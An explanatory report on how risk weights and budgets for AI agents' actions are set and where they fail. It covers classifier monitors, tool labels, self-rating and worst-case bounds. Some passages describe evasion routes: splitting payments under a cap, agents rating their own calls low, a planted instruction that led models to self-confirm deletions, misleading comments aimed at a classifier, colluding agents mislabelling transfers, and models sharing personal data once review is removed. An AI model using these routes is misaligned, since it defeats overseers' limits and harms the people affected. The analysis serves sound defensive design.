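| 2 | Does it move money above a set cap? | High monetary | Yes |
| 3 | Does it move money within the cap? | Low monetary | Zero |
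| 4 | Does it overwrite or remove data irreversibly? | Destructive | Yes |
| 5 | Does it overwrite or remove data reversibly? | Modifying write | Yes |
| 6 | Does it only add data? | Additive write | Zero |
| 7 | None of these | Read-only | Zero |

Three classes of action carry no charge because the operator approves them in advance. An agent can add internal notes or issue small store credits repeatedly without using the main budget, so an obvious way to avoid the charge on a large payment is to split it into several that each fall under the cap for small payments.

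For the other four classes, the program sets each action's charge by estimating how much more the action could lose than a safe substitute, such as asking a person, and adding a margin for error. A $5,000 refund and a $50,000 refund can therefore fall in the same class and have different charges. In Chen's stress tests, the charge was 125 or 175 units for changing a record (depending on which record the agent chose), 675 for a $500 refund, and 1,000 for a destructive action. In a separate test on a real database, the charge for dropping a table was about 6,400.

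The system checks for external commitments first because Chen considers them the hardest to insure: a company can't reverse an obligation to a third party by itself. But in the stress tests, the charge for a generic external commitment was only 230 units, less than a quarter of the charge for a destructive action, so an action that fits both classes gets the lower charge. For example, a simple version of the system treated a database command to drop a table, sent through a general-purpose tool, as an external commitment and charged 230. Chen's stricter version checks the command first and charges 1,000.

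Classifying by properties works better than classifying by name when a tool's name is misleading. For example, Chen's system gave a tool called "archive account" the full destructive charge when its settings requested a permanent deletion. But someone still has to answer the yes-or-no questions, and the answers aren't always obvious. Chen's paper lists booking a flight as a high monetary action in its table of examples but as an external commitment in its account of the airline tests. Chen did not test different values of the monetary cap, so there is no evidence on how much the results depend on it.

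### Scores from rules and a language model

A program can also work out a fresh score for each call. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, start with a rule-based cost:

cost = base × operation × recipient × personal data + name penalty

| Part | Values |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 for low risk, 2 for medium, 6 for high, 12 for critical |
| Operation | 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending, 2.2 for an irreversible action |
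| Recipient | 1.8 if external, otherwise 1 |
| Personal data | 1 + 1.5p^1.5, where p is a detection score from 0 to 1 |
| Name penalty | Up to 2, for words such as "payment" or "admin" in the tool's name |

The base depends largely on keywords. Two danger words in a tool's name make a call critical, as does one danger word with an external recipient or enough personal data. "Send" and "email" are both danger words, so a tool called "send_email" is always critical. An external email with no personal data has a weight of 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9, compared with 21.6 for an email to a colleague and 0.4 for a search.

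The budget is 20, so under these rules alone the agent could not send any email. A language model, GPT-5-mini, also reads the tool's name, its inputs and the context, and returns a risk score from 0 to 1. Scores below 0.3 mean low risk and those above 0.85 mean critical risk. The program combines this score with the rule-based cost to get the final cost. The score can reflect whether an email fits the user's request, which a keyword list cannot, but an operator can no longer look up an action's cost in advance.

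To test sensitivity to scoring errors, Pan and colleagues altered 10% of the evaluator's scores at random. The attack success rate rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors partly cancel out because the system averages over many scores. The test does not cover consistent errors, such as those from a model that regularly rates emails too high. In another test, the system flagged 37% of harmless cases as risky and missed 4% of risky ones.

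### A high quantile of what people can't recover

The methods described so far mostly rate how dangerous an action looks. Mohammadi's charge for purchasing orders is instead an estimate of exposure. To set a weight this way, an operator collects cases of an action going wrong, subtracts what refunds, cancellations or backups recovered, and picks a high quantile of the remaining losses, a figure that nearly all of them don't exceed.

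A high quantile is usually more cautious than an average, but it can miss rare disasters entirely. Suppose 99 out of 100 deletions do no harm because a backup exists, and the other one costs $50,000. The average loss is $500. The 95% quantile is zero, because at least 95% of deletions cost nothing. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is $10,000, because one of those five deletions costs $50,000 and the other four cost nothing.

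Pan and colleagues use a measure of this last kind. Before an action, their system samples 200 possible outputs from the agent, scores each one and averages the 11 highest scores, with slightly more weight on the very highest. It blocks the action if the result exceeds the remaining budget. But the samples vary only the agent's output, not the state of the world, such as whether a backup exists, and the scores don't account for recovery.

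Chen's charges are also meant to cover the loss in nearly all cases. To be 95% sure that this holds throughout a run, Chen divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the actions. In a run of 20 actions, each gets 0.25%, so each charge has to cover 99.75% of outcomes. An operator would need about 400 past cases to expect even one loss above that level. A busy company might have that many refunds, but few will have 400 permanent deletions to learn from.

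### One external email in four schemes

The schemes use different units, so the fairest way to compare them is by how each weights an external email relative to a permanent deletion. The last column shows how many emails an agent could send on a budget just large enough for two deletions.

| Scheme | External email | Permanent deletion | Email ÷ deletion | Emails allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and Babu | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 2 |
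| Xu and colleagues, irreversibility only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Chen, stress tests | 230 | 1,000 | 0.23 | 8 |
| Pan and colleagues, rules only | 38.9 | 13.2 | 2.9 | 0 |

The 13.2 figure is for a tool named "delete_record" that handles no personal data and has no external recipient. The customer-service company in the earlier example, with weights of 4 and 10, would allow five emails.

Much of the disagreement arises because the numbers serve different purposes. Iyer and Babu use theirs to decide whether an agent should see a tool before someone has authorised its use. Any tool visible to outsiders goes in their top tier, and they don't rank tools within that tier. Xu and colleagues rate only how hard the action is to undo. Nobody can unsend an email, but the sender can follow it with a correction, so rating it just below a permanent deletion is reasonable.

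Chen estimates the loss from an action, and a typical email probably causes a company a smaller loss than a destroyed database. Pan and colleagues are mainly defending against attackers who hijack an agent, often to send private data out of a company, so it makes sense for them to treat an external message as more suspicious than an internal deletion. An operator who copied their cost weights into a budget meant to prevent accidents would block most emails but allow a deletion.

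### What a fixed weight leaves out

An agent can use the same tool to email one customer a parcel's arrival time or to email the whole customer list to a stranger. Iyer and Babu's scheme gives both emails a weight of 4. Pan and colleagues' rules partly distinguish them by raising the cost of an external email from 38.9 to 97.2 if the detector is certain that it contains personal data.

The weights can also ignore the amount of money. Iyer and Babu give a transfer a weight of 4 whether it moves $10 or $10 million. Pan and colleagues' rules have no term for the amount either, although their language model receives the inputs. Chen's charges do rise with the amount.

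The risk of an action can also depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent might read the customer database and then email its contents to someone outside. The first three schemes put no weight on reading, and a fixed weight for the email doesn't depend on what the agent has just read. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool can be harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others, and leave this to future work. Even a single tool can be hard to weight, because updating a calendar event is usually trivial but could move a legal deadline.

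Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, provide a useful list of what else can change. Their rubric has six dimensions:

- how harmful the direct result is
- how many people or things it affects
- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on them
- whether someone can review the action before it takes effect
- whether anyone can restore what it changes

The researchers use the rubric to write test scenarios and don't assign weights to it. Starting from 157 recorded runs, they changed one dimension at a time and asked 20 models for the next action. Language models then judged whether each action was safe. When the researchers removed the chance of review, 45 of the 86 cases (52%) in which agents had acted safely became unsafe. Increasing the number of people or things affected made 14 of 78 safe cases (18%) unsafe.

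In one scenario, models that had refrained from sharing customers' personal data outside the company shared it once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. The data was the same, so a weight fixed by the type of action would not have changed. Expected loss depends on both how agents behave and how much harm follows, and these results measure only the behavior. A weight that was adequate when an employee checked every email may be too low once nobody checks them.

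### Would two people choose the same weights?

There is very little evidence on whether people agree about the weights. Two annotators independently rated the roughly 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's test set, but the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed. They disagreed, for example, on whether creating a draft is low risk (0) or medium risk (1). In Chen's scheme, drafting an email has a weight of zero because it only adds data. Neither Chen nor Pan and colleagues report comparing independent ratings of the same actions.

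Xu and colleagues had an expert review the labels on 300 recorded runs, and the expert left 295 unchanged. The expert saw the suggested labels first and had only to accept or correct them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than independent labeling would have been. The expert also rated the reasoning behind each loss estimate, judging it fully sound in 54% of the runs and partly sound in the rest.

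The best figures on agreement come from Shang and colleagues, who had three people judge 84 actions as safe or unsafe. The three agreed 89% of the time, and their agreement scored 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A panel of five language models matched the human verdict in 79% of all cases, and in 97% of the cases where all five models agreed. People can evidently agree fairly well on whether an action is unsafe when the scenario is described to them. Setting a weight is harder, because two people who both consider an email unsafe may still disagree about how many such emails are as bad as one deletion.

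## Who sets the weights, and what interests do they have?

People can disagree about how many emails are as bad as one deletion, so the weight depends on who sets it. Most of the parties who could set it have a stake in the choice. A low weight lets an agent finish more work without stopping, while a high one protects whoever would pay for the damage or take the blame. The motives in the table follow from each party's position, though not everyone acts on them.

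| Who decides | What they know best | Why they might want a low weight | Why they might want a high weight | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool author | What the code does | More agents use the tool freely | Less blame for accidents | Anyone who can read the code |
| Agent builder | How agents behave across many customers | A smoother product | Fewer public failures | Outside testers |
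| Deploying organisation | Its data, backups and customers | More work per employee | It bears many of the losses | Its risk officers and auditors |
| End user | What they asked for | Fewer interruptions | Their own files are at stake | Their employer |
| Model as rater | The details of the call | An agent rating itself can finish its task | Its developer may have trained it to be cautious | Whoever tests the model |
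| Insurer | Losses across many customers | Cheaper cover attracts customers | Higher premiums, fewer claims | Insurance regulators |
| Military commander | The mission | Fewer pauses in an operation | Responsibility for what the agent does | Superiors and later reviews |
| Regulator | Accidents across an industry | Pressure from the firms it regulates | Blame after a disaster | Courts and legislators |

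### Tool authors and their labels

An operator who connects an agent to someone else's tool often has only the tool author's description to rely on. The Model Context Protocol lets the author attach four yes-or-no labels, called annotations.

| Annotation | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite, not just add | Yes |
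| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

An operator can turn a tool's labels into numeric weights, such as 0 for read-only and 10 for destructive. The tool's author, who chooses the labels, would then be setting the weight, and has a reason to set it low. *Tool Annotations*, the software company Outreach's guide to its own tools, describes tools labeled read-only as safe to approve automatically.

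A server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as the protocol's maintainers acknowledge in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification requires the agent's software to treat these labels, called annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets that software determine how much to rely on them. During the design discussions, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how anyone could use a label they couldn't trust. Honest developers also lack information. A developer who writes an email search tool can't know whether the same agent can also send what it finds to strangers.

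Missing labels seem to be a bigger problem than false ones. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers and got 195 running. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. 72 servers had annotations on every tool, and 122 had none. Under the protocol's cautious defaults, an operator would have to weight an unlabelled lookup like a possible deletion, and two lookups at 10 units each would use up the customer-service agent's budget of 20. Treating unlabelled tools as harmless would avoid this, but then an author could get a weight of zero for any tool by leaving it unlabelled.

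*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examined 41 applications and developer kits that connect agents to tools. In 39 of them, labelling a tool destructive did not affect whether a person had to approve a call to it. The paper also paired 269 destructive tools with 25 of the applications and estimated that 60.7% of the pairs would run the tool without anyone's approval. If every application asked for approval before running any tool whose author hadn't labelled it safe, that figure would fall to 5.4%, but the applications would also ask about harmless tools that looked destructive in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%.

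The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose authors labelled them read-only or non-destructive. Some of these labels may be correct. Yao and colleagues used language models to decide which tools were destructive, and people who rechecked 60 tools disagreed with the models five times, always over actions they considered reversible or harmless.

Authors may also expect someone else to deal with the risk. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation step by default because its developers assume the agent's software will ask the user.

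### Companies that build agents

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, uses a small language model to judge actions that its lists of allowed commands and its sandbox don't cover. Gomes and McPeak describe the system in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The model considers what the user asked for and how bad a mistake would be, then allows or blocks the action before it runs. It can read files before deciding, because the effect of running a script depends on what the script contains. It keeps no running total across actions, so it works like a per-action cap with a new weight for every call.

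Cursor's staff wrote the policy, built the labelled test set and ran the tests. They took 6,122 cases from about 12 hours of the company's own sessions. Normal use produced too few dangerous cases, so they added synthetic ones, such as agents reading secrets or touching production data. They also ran cases repeatedly to find unstable judgements, such as an action the classifier allowed six times and blocked four, which they usually took as a sign that the policy or prompt was too vague.

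Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak give no figure for dangerous actions that the classifier let through, so a customer can tell that the agent interrupts less often but not whether it has become safer.

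Anthropic has released figures on misses for a similar classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code. Pik (2026), writing for the security company Backslash, cites a 17% miss rate on "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* reports that in a later Anthropic study, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted. Anthropic benefits if people trust its classifier, so independent tests would be better evidence, but other testers can at least check a published miss rate.

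### Deploying organisations and end users

The organisation that uses an agent knows which databases have backups and which customers would sue. But the people who know this best are often the ones who want the agent running soon. *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for banks, addresses this by having the head of the business line give each agent an impact score from 1 to 10, which the bank's Chief Risk Officer or a delegate must countersign. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10.

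The score rates the whole agent, not each action, but the incentives are similar. *Recursive Governance* requires agents in the highest risk tier to pass tests with planted instructions and supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning, while those in the lowest tier need only checks on their outputs. A manager who argues for a low score could save months of work. The risk officer doesn't share that motive, but probably has to rely on the manager's account of what the agent does.

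Unlike tool authors, end users know what they asked for, but they judge poorly when they have to decide call by call. Pik cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and the 1,053 paid testers in the study that Hyrax describes caught only 13.6% of the planted commands. A user who sets a limit beforehand, such as $200 per transfer, may choose more carefully than one who is waiting for the agent to finish.

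Companies can also take the choice away from individual users. Anthropic has made its classifier the default on most subscription plans but is giving administrators at large organisations time to review the change first (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### Should an agent rate its own actions?

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has the model rate the risk of its own tool calls. It adds a required risk field to every tool that isn't read-only, and the model fills it in as it writes the call. By default, the software asks the user for confirmation only if the rating is high or unknown. This needs no second model and uses all the information the agent has about the task.

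The objection to letting an agent rate the risk of its own actions is that its ratings are least reliable in the cases a budget is meant to guard against, when the agent has misunderstood its task, followed an attacker's instructions or pursued a goal of its own. An agent that deletes a folder because it wrongly believes the contents are duplicates will also believe that the deletion is low-risk. An agent that intends harm has a reason to choose a low rating.

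Yao and colleagues built a note-keeping tool that deleted a note only if the call included a confirmation flag, which the model could set itself. They then planted an instruction to delete a second note that the user had not mentioned. Even when the planted text did not mention the flag, the models set it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. The test used five low-cost models, one of which never attempted the planted deletion, so stronger models may resist such attacks better. But the flag was not an independent check, because the same model requested and confirmed the deletion.

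Removing the risk field isn't enough to keep the agent from influencing the weights on its actions, because a separate classifier could still rely on the agent's explanation of why an action is safe. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from the record before its classifier reads it. Cursor's classifier can read files in the workspace, including those the agent has written, so an agent or attacker could put a misleading comment there.

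Chen's system determines an action's class from the tool's specification and ignores how the model describes the action. An agent might also try to lower its charge by making an unclear request. In that case, the program lists up to five actions the agent could plausibly have meant and uses the highest charge among them.

Mohammadi also insists that charges never come from the model, but he concedes that a charge is "only as trusted as the specification author and its auditor". His system also relies on the registry that identifies each type of action, the software around each tool and the records of which principal an agent works for. A mistake in any of these could affect every agent that uses the system, whereas a bad self-rating affects one call.

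Even so, trusting the specification's author is usually the better choice. The author writes the specification before the task begins, so a planted instruction can't change it halfway through. Other people can inspect the specification, and they know whom to hold responsible if it's wrong.

### Military commanders

Sahoo's framework for military agents divides the work among four parties.

| Party | Job |
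|---|---|
| Developers | Score each tool call from 0 to 1 and build the accounting into the agent |
| Procurement agencies | Verify the scores and check that nothing can bypass the budget |
| Operational commanders | Set the budget for each mission and authorise its renewal |
| National regulators | Set minimum standards for how developers score actions |

A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting a weapons release authorisation scores 1. With the budget of 5 from Sahoo's drone scenario, an agent able to transmit these authorisations could send five before it had to pause. A commander could set a smaller budget to prevent this, but that would also leave less room for routine actions.

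Commanders know the mission and are responsible for it, so they are a natural choice to set the budget. But they also want to complete the mission, and pausing an agent mid-operation could put people at risk. Sahoo's proposal lets them renew the budget without limiting how often, so a commander under pressure could keep renewing it until it no longer restrained the agent. A review after a serious loss of control can hold the commander, the developer or the procurement agency accountable, but only after the mission.

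An enemy, by contrast, might benefit from high weights. Sahoo warns that adversaries could trigger the safeguards to make agents stop working. In the drone scenario, false sensor data leads one drone to reposition itself and transmit reports, which helps reduce the remaining budget from 98% to 71%. The system then freezes the budgets and limits all eight drones to reversible actions, mainly because of other warning signs.

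In Sahoo's design, the agent also keeps its own running total. An agent that can alter this total doesn't need to influence its weights, so a separate program should keep it.

### Insurers and regulators

An insurer has a financial reason to get the weights right, because it loses money if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. But it cares only about losses it has to pay. Xu and colleagues estimate the expected claim as

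L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the probability of a claim, v measures how clearly the agent caused the loss, ρ is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the limit on cover. Suppose the deductible is $10,000, the limit is $100,000 and the customer keeps 20%. If the agent clearly caused the loss, the insurer pays $80,000 for a loss of $110,000 and the same $80,000 for a loss of $2 million. It therefore has little reason to weight the larger disaster more heavily, and no direct reason to count harm to people who can't make a claim.

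Customers who benefit from inaccurate prices would also have good reason to oppose more accurate weights. In a synthetic portfolio, Xu and colleagues found that charging everyone the same price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000.

Regulators could compare accidents across companies, but they know little about any one company's systems. They have a reason to be cautious, because the public tends to notice a disaster more than the useful work a strict rule prevents. So far the examples of regulators in this role are proposals. Sahoo would have them set scoring standards, while Osogami would have them review the actions and limits that developers file.

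### When the developer writes both the list and the yardstick

A developer who both chooses an agent's actions and decides how to measure them can make the agent look safer without changing what it does. In the customer-service example, a company that cuts the weight of a deletion from 10 to 5 can let its agent delete four records instead of two while still advertising a budget of 20.

Complaints are likely to push weights down even if nobody sets out to cheat. Users notice when a weight is too high because the agent keeps stopping, but, as Mohammadi points out, a weight that is too low fails silently. The people most harmed by a low weight, such as customers whose records the agent might delete, usually have no say in the weights and may not know they exist.

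Auditors could correct some of this. Chen's system permanently records each action's class, charge and outcome, and the budget before and after. Mohammadi proposes comparing charges with payment records that show how much money people recovered. This would reveal a weight that is regularly too low, but probably not one that leaves out a rare disaster. Auditors can also check labels before anything goes wrong. Yao and colleagues had two language models read the code of 24 tools and 30 test servers whose safeguards the researchers already knew, and both models classified all of them correctly. So when the code is public, outsiders can easily check labels, though not weights.

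Liability would give developers a reason to look for low weights themselves. Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim responsibility for the wider losses their agents cause, so the developer who set the weight may pay nothing. Insurance could help by making dangerous agents more expensive to run, as long as customers can't mislead the insurer. Chen plans a separate paper on operators who try to mislead insurers, for instance by hiding common ownership.

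### Choosing the size of the budget

Different people should set the weights and the budget, because the weights estimate harm and the size of the budget determines how much harm to accept. An engineer may know that a deleted record is hard to recover, but whoever is accountable for the loss should decide whether the company risks losing two records or twenty.

Mohammadi's purchasing simulation shows why the facts about the actions don't determine the budget. The owner was willing to accept $250,000 of exposure. With a $250,000 budget, the agents completed all their routine purchases before a sudden rush to buy, but only 14% of the purchases in the rush. A $125,000 budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases. A $500,000 budget allowed more of the rush purchases, but the real exposure exceeded the owner's limit in up to 33% of runs. The charges were the same in all three cases, but a cautious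 owner and an ambitious one could reasonably choose different budgets.

Separating the two decisions works only if the person who sets the budget knows what a unit means. Halving every weight has the same effect as doubling the budget, since

c(a₁)/2 + … + c(aₙ)/2 ≤ B is the same rule as c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ 2B.

A military commander who sets a budget of 5 doesn't control how much the agent may do if the developer can rescale the scores without telling the commander. Charging in dollars makes rescaling harder to hide, because someone can compare a charge of $5,200 with an actual loss, while a score of 0.4 has no obvious meaning outside the system.

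The person who controls the budget shouldn't be able to change the weights either. If the customer-service company wants its agent to finish the job with two deletions, it can raise the budget from 20 to 30 or halve the weight of a deletion. Either change lets the run finish, but only the larger budget makes it clear that the company has accepted more risk. To prevent a similar trick, Chen publishes and fixes the cap below which payments carry no charge, so that an operator with a large budget can't reclassify large refunds as small ones. Mohammadi has a trusted pricing service supply the charges and a separate budget authority set the limit.

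## What does a budget guarantee when some weights are wrong?

A budget limits total charges, but its owner wants to limit total harm. The two totals match only if every weight equals the harm its action does. If some weights are too low, the budget may still limit harm, but at a higher level than the owner intended. That level depends on the action that does the most harm per unit of charge.

### The worst-ratio bound

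Assume for now that harms add up and that each kind of action always does the same harm. Let w(a) be the weight of action a and h(a) its true harm, and let k be the largest value of h(a)/w(a) among the actions the agent can take. For any run that stays within a budget B,

total harm = Σ h(aᵢ) ≤ k × Σ w(aᵢ) ≤ k × B

The first step holds because no action does more than k units of harm per unit of charge. An agent that spends its whole budget on the action with the highest ratio of harm to charge does k × B units of harm, or slightly less if the weight doesn't divide evenly into the budget. The most underweighted action therefore determines the guarantee, however accurate the other weights are.

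Suppose the customer-service company got two of its four weights wrong:

| Action | Weight | True harm | Harm per unit of charge | Most that a budget of 20 allows | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | 0 | 0.02 | Unlimited | Any number | Unlimited |
| Edit a draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Send an email | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Delete a record | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

The company believes it has limited harm to 20 units per request, but five emails use up the budget of 20 and do 40 units of harm. Lookups are worse because they use none of the budget. Each one exposes a customer's details slightly, and 10,000 of them do 200 units of harm. Even an ordinary run exceeds the intended limit. The agent that removed one duplicate record in the earlier example used exactly its budget of 20, but its two emails, two edits and one deletion did 28 units of harm.

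Raising the other weights doesn't help. If the company doubled the weight of a deletion, five emails would still do 40 units of harm. Halving the budget to 10 would bring the limit on harm from actions that count against the budget back to 20, but one deletion would then use up the whole budget. It would be better to raise the weight of an email to 8. The duplicate-record run would then need 28 units of budget, so the program would stop it before the last email, and the company would have to decide openly whether to allow 28 units of harm.

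Actions with a weight of zero need their own limit. If the company allows 100 lookups per request, those lookups can add at most 2 units of harm, and the worst case with the original weights becomes 42. Chen's separate budget for reads works this way.

An error that affects every weight equally is easy to correct. If all the weights were half the true harm, halving the budget would restore the intended limit without favouring one action over another. Guarding against uneven errors restricts the agent more. A company that trusts its weights only to within a factor of three can guarantee only that a budget of 20 limits harm to 60 units. To guarantee a limit of 20, it would have to cut the budget to 6.7, which is less than the weight of a single deletion.

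### Why agents favour underpriced actions

The bound describes the worst run an agent could make, which may be very different from what it usually does. But an agent that tries to get as much done as possible within its budget has a reason to move towards the worst case. It will prefer actions with a high value per unit of charge, and for an action with value v,

v/w = (v/h) × (h/w)

The first factor, which the company wants the agent to consider, is how much good the action does per unit of harm. The second is the error in the action's weight. The agent has access only to their product, so an action can look attractive either because it is efficient or because its weight is too low.

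Suppose an email advances the customer-service agent's task by 6 points, an edit by 1 and a deletion by 10. At the company's weights, an email yields 1.5 points per unit of charge, while an edit or a deletion yields 1. If the agent has useful emails to send, it will send five, making 30 points of progress and causing 40 units of harm. With the correct weight of 8, an email would yield only 0.75 points per unit, so the agent would choose edits and deletions instead, making 20 points of progress and causing 20 units of harm.

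An agent can exploit a weight that is too low without deceiving anyone, knowing the weight is wrong, or even seeing the weights. If developers train it in an environment that enforces the budget, runs that rely on underweighted actions will finish more often and get more reward, so training will reinforce those actions. Underweighted actions that do nothing for the task have no such advantage. Lookups usually help at least a little, so an agent has little reason to stop making them if they don't count against the budget.

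A larger set of tools makes the problem worse. If the errors in the weights are random, the tools with the highest value per unit of charge will tend to have weights that are too low. Similarly, the lowest bid for a building job often comes from the contractor who underestimated the work.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning has a standard model for this kind of problem, the constrained Markov decision process. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and incurs a cost c(s, a). The designer looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises

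E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E means the average over possible runs and d is the limit on cost. If the harm of an action never exceeds k times its cost in any state, the average harm is at most k × d. This is the worst-ratio bound again.

A common way to train an agent under a budget is to have it maximise reward minus λ × cost, and adjust λ until the average cost meets the limit. With λ at 1, sending an email worth 6 points of reward shows a gain of 2 if its cost weight is 4 and a loss of 2 if the weight is 8. A better training method will more reliably find the best policy for the costs it is given, even when that policy takes advantage of a cost that is too low.

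The usual constraint is also looser than a budget in one respect, because it limits the average cost across runs. A policy could meet a limit of 20 by costing nothing in nine runs out of ten and 200 in the tenth. A program that checks the total before each action would stop the tenth run at 20. However, the costs in the model can depend on the state of the world, while most tables of weights leave that out. Mohammadi's distinction is that constrained reinforcement learning limits costs while training a single agent's policy, whereas his budget is applied outside the agents and adds up the costs of all their actions.

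### When harms combine

The worst-ratio bound can fail if actions do more harm together than separately. Suppose the customer-service agent looks up 5,000 customers and emails the list to a stranger. This uses 4 units of its budget. The separate harms are 100 for the lookups and 8 for the email, but the leak could do far more damage than their sum. When actions do less harm together than separately, the bound overstates the harm but still holds. For example, deleting the same record twice does no more harm than deleting it once.

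The bound would hold again if h(a) were redefined as the most harm the action could add after any sequence of earlier actions. A run's total harm is the sum of what each action adds, so it could not exceed k × B. But an email's weight would then have to cover a leak of the whole customer database, and a deletion's weight the loss of the last backup. With a budget suited to ordinary work, the agent probably could not send even one email.

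Charges based on a high quantile of losses have a related flaw, even when the losses are independent. In the earlier example, a deletion had a 1% chance of costing $50,000 and otherwise cost nothing, so its 95% quantile was zero. Over six such deletions, the chance of at least one loss is 5.9%, so the 95% quantile of the total loss is $50,000, but the charges still add up to zero. Mohammadi acknowledges that quantiles can fail in this way. He notes that expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, does not, because its value for a total never exceeds the sum of its values for the parts.

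### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi's purchasing simulation tests how often wrong charges lead to an overdraw, meaning that real exposure exceeds the limit the budget was supposed to enforce. Fifty agents each buy for one product line over 1,000 time steps, and the company tolerates $250,000 of exposure. In calm periods, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing a purchase at each step. A price alert raises the chance to 1 in 20 for 50 steps, so agents propose about 24 purchases in calm periods and 125 during the alert. The median purchase is worth about $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average. The simulation ran 300 times for each setting.

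The standard charge of 0.52 times an order's value has a wide safety margin, because the average loss is 0.25 times the value. The table's third and fourth columns follow from these figures, and the last column gives the simulation's results for a budget of $250,000.

| Charges | Charge on a $10,000 order | Orders that fit in the budget | Average loss on those orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
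| Half the correct level | $2,600 | $962,000 | $240,000 | 32% of runs overdraw |
| Correct | $5,200 | $481,000 | $120,000 | No run overdraws |
| Four times the correct level | $20,800 | $120,000 | $30,000 | Agents carry out 5% of the proposed value |

Halving the charges raises the average loss to just below the limit, and ordinary variation pushes about a third of the runs over it. The budget's record shows no problem, because the recorded total is still within $250,000.

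Even correct charges don't guarantee that the company's losses will stay within the amount it tolerates. If it recovered nothing on $481,000 of orders, it would lose nearly twice that amount. None of the 300 runs overdrew the budget, which puts the probability of an overdraw below 1.3% with 95% confidence. The budget works here because good and bad recoveries tend to average out over many orders.

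Doubling the budget has the same effect as halving every charge, which is why the $500,000 budget described earlier overdrew about as often, in up to 33% of runs. The risk begins to rise when the budget passes about $375,000. With a $250,000 budget, the agents have spent everything by the end of the rush, so routine purchases have to wait until the budget refills. When Mohammadi let an approver admit up to 50 purchases per period, 93% of purchases after the rush went ahead, with $75,000 in additional, approved exposure.

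These tests scale all the charges together, and the simulated agents propose the same purchases whatever the charges are, so the tests leave out the tendency to favour underpriced actions. Another of Mohammadi's tests comes closer to capturing it by mixing refundable and final purchases and charging each type for its likely loss. With correct labels, the agents carried out 1.8 times as much business as under a cap on the face value of orders. This advantage fell to 1.2 times as the two types became more alike. When a group of colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and overdrew the budget in 77% of runs. Charging by type lets agents do more business, but it also gives a large discount to anyone who can choose the label.

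In a final test, the losses were correlated. The event that set off the rush also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, so an order charged at 0.52 times its value lost 0.75 times its value on average. In 59% of runs, the budget was overdrawn. Raising the charges at the start of the rush prevented this only if the rush was detected almost instantly. With a delay of five steps in a rush of 50, 39% of runs still overdrew. A delay of ten steps was no better than no detection, because the agents had already committed most of the budget by then.

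### Ethereum's gas schedule

The best-documented case of hand-set weights in use is Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared ledger and run programs on it. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold and move money. Every computer that checks the ledger has to repeat every operation, so one slow program delays the whole network. Ethereum's designers therefore gave each operation a weight, measured in units called gas. The network adds transactions to the ledger in batches called blocks and limits the total gas in each block.

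In the terms used for agents, an operation's gas cost is a weight, the block's gas limit is a budget, and the harm is the computing time the operation takes from everyone else. The user also pays a fee for the gas, which makes waste expensive. Perez and Livshits explain in *Broken Metre* (2020) that the designers sorted most operations into tiers of 0, 2, 3, 5 or 10 gas and wrote special rules for the rest. A short program that multiplies two numbers and stores the result uses 20,014 gas, including 20,000 for storage. Every transaction also has a base charge of 21,000 gas.

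The original gas costs were meant to make every operation use one unit of gas per microsecond. If they had, the gas limit would have reliably limited a block's running time. When some operations miss that target, the longest possible block takes the gas limit multiplied by the largest ratio of time to gas, as in the worst-ratio bound.

### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, an attacker found an operation with a very high ratio. EXTCODESIZE returns the size of another program and cost 20 gas, the same as four multiplications. But a computer running it may have to fetch data from disk, which is far slower than arithmetic. In an alert to the people running the network, *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*, Wilcke (2016) reported that the attacker was calling the operation about 50,000 times per block.

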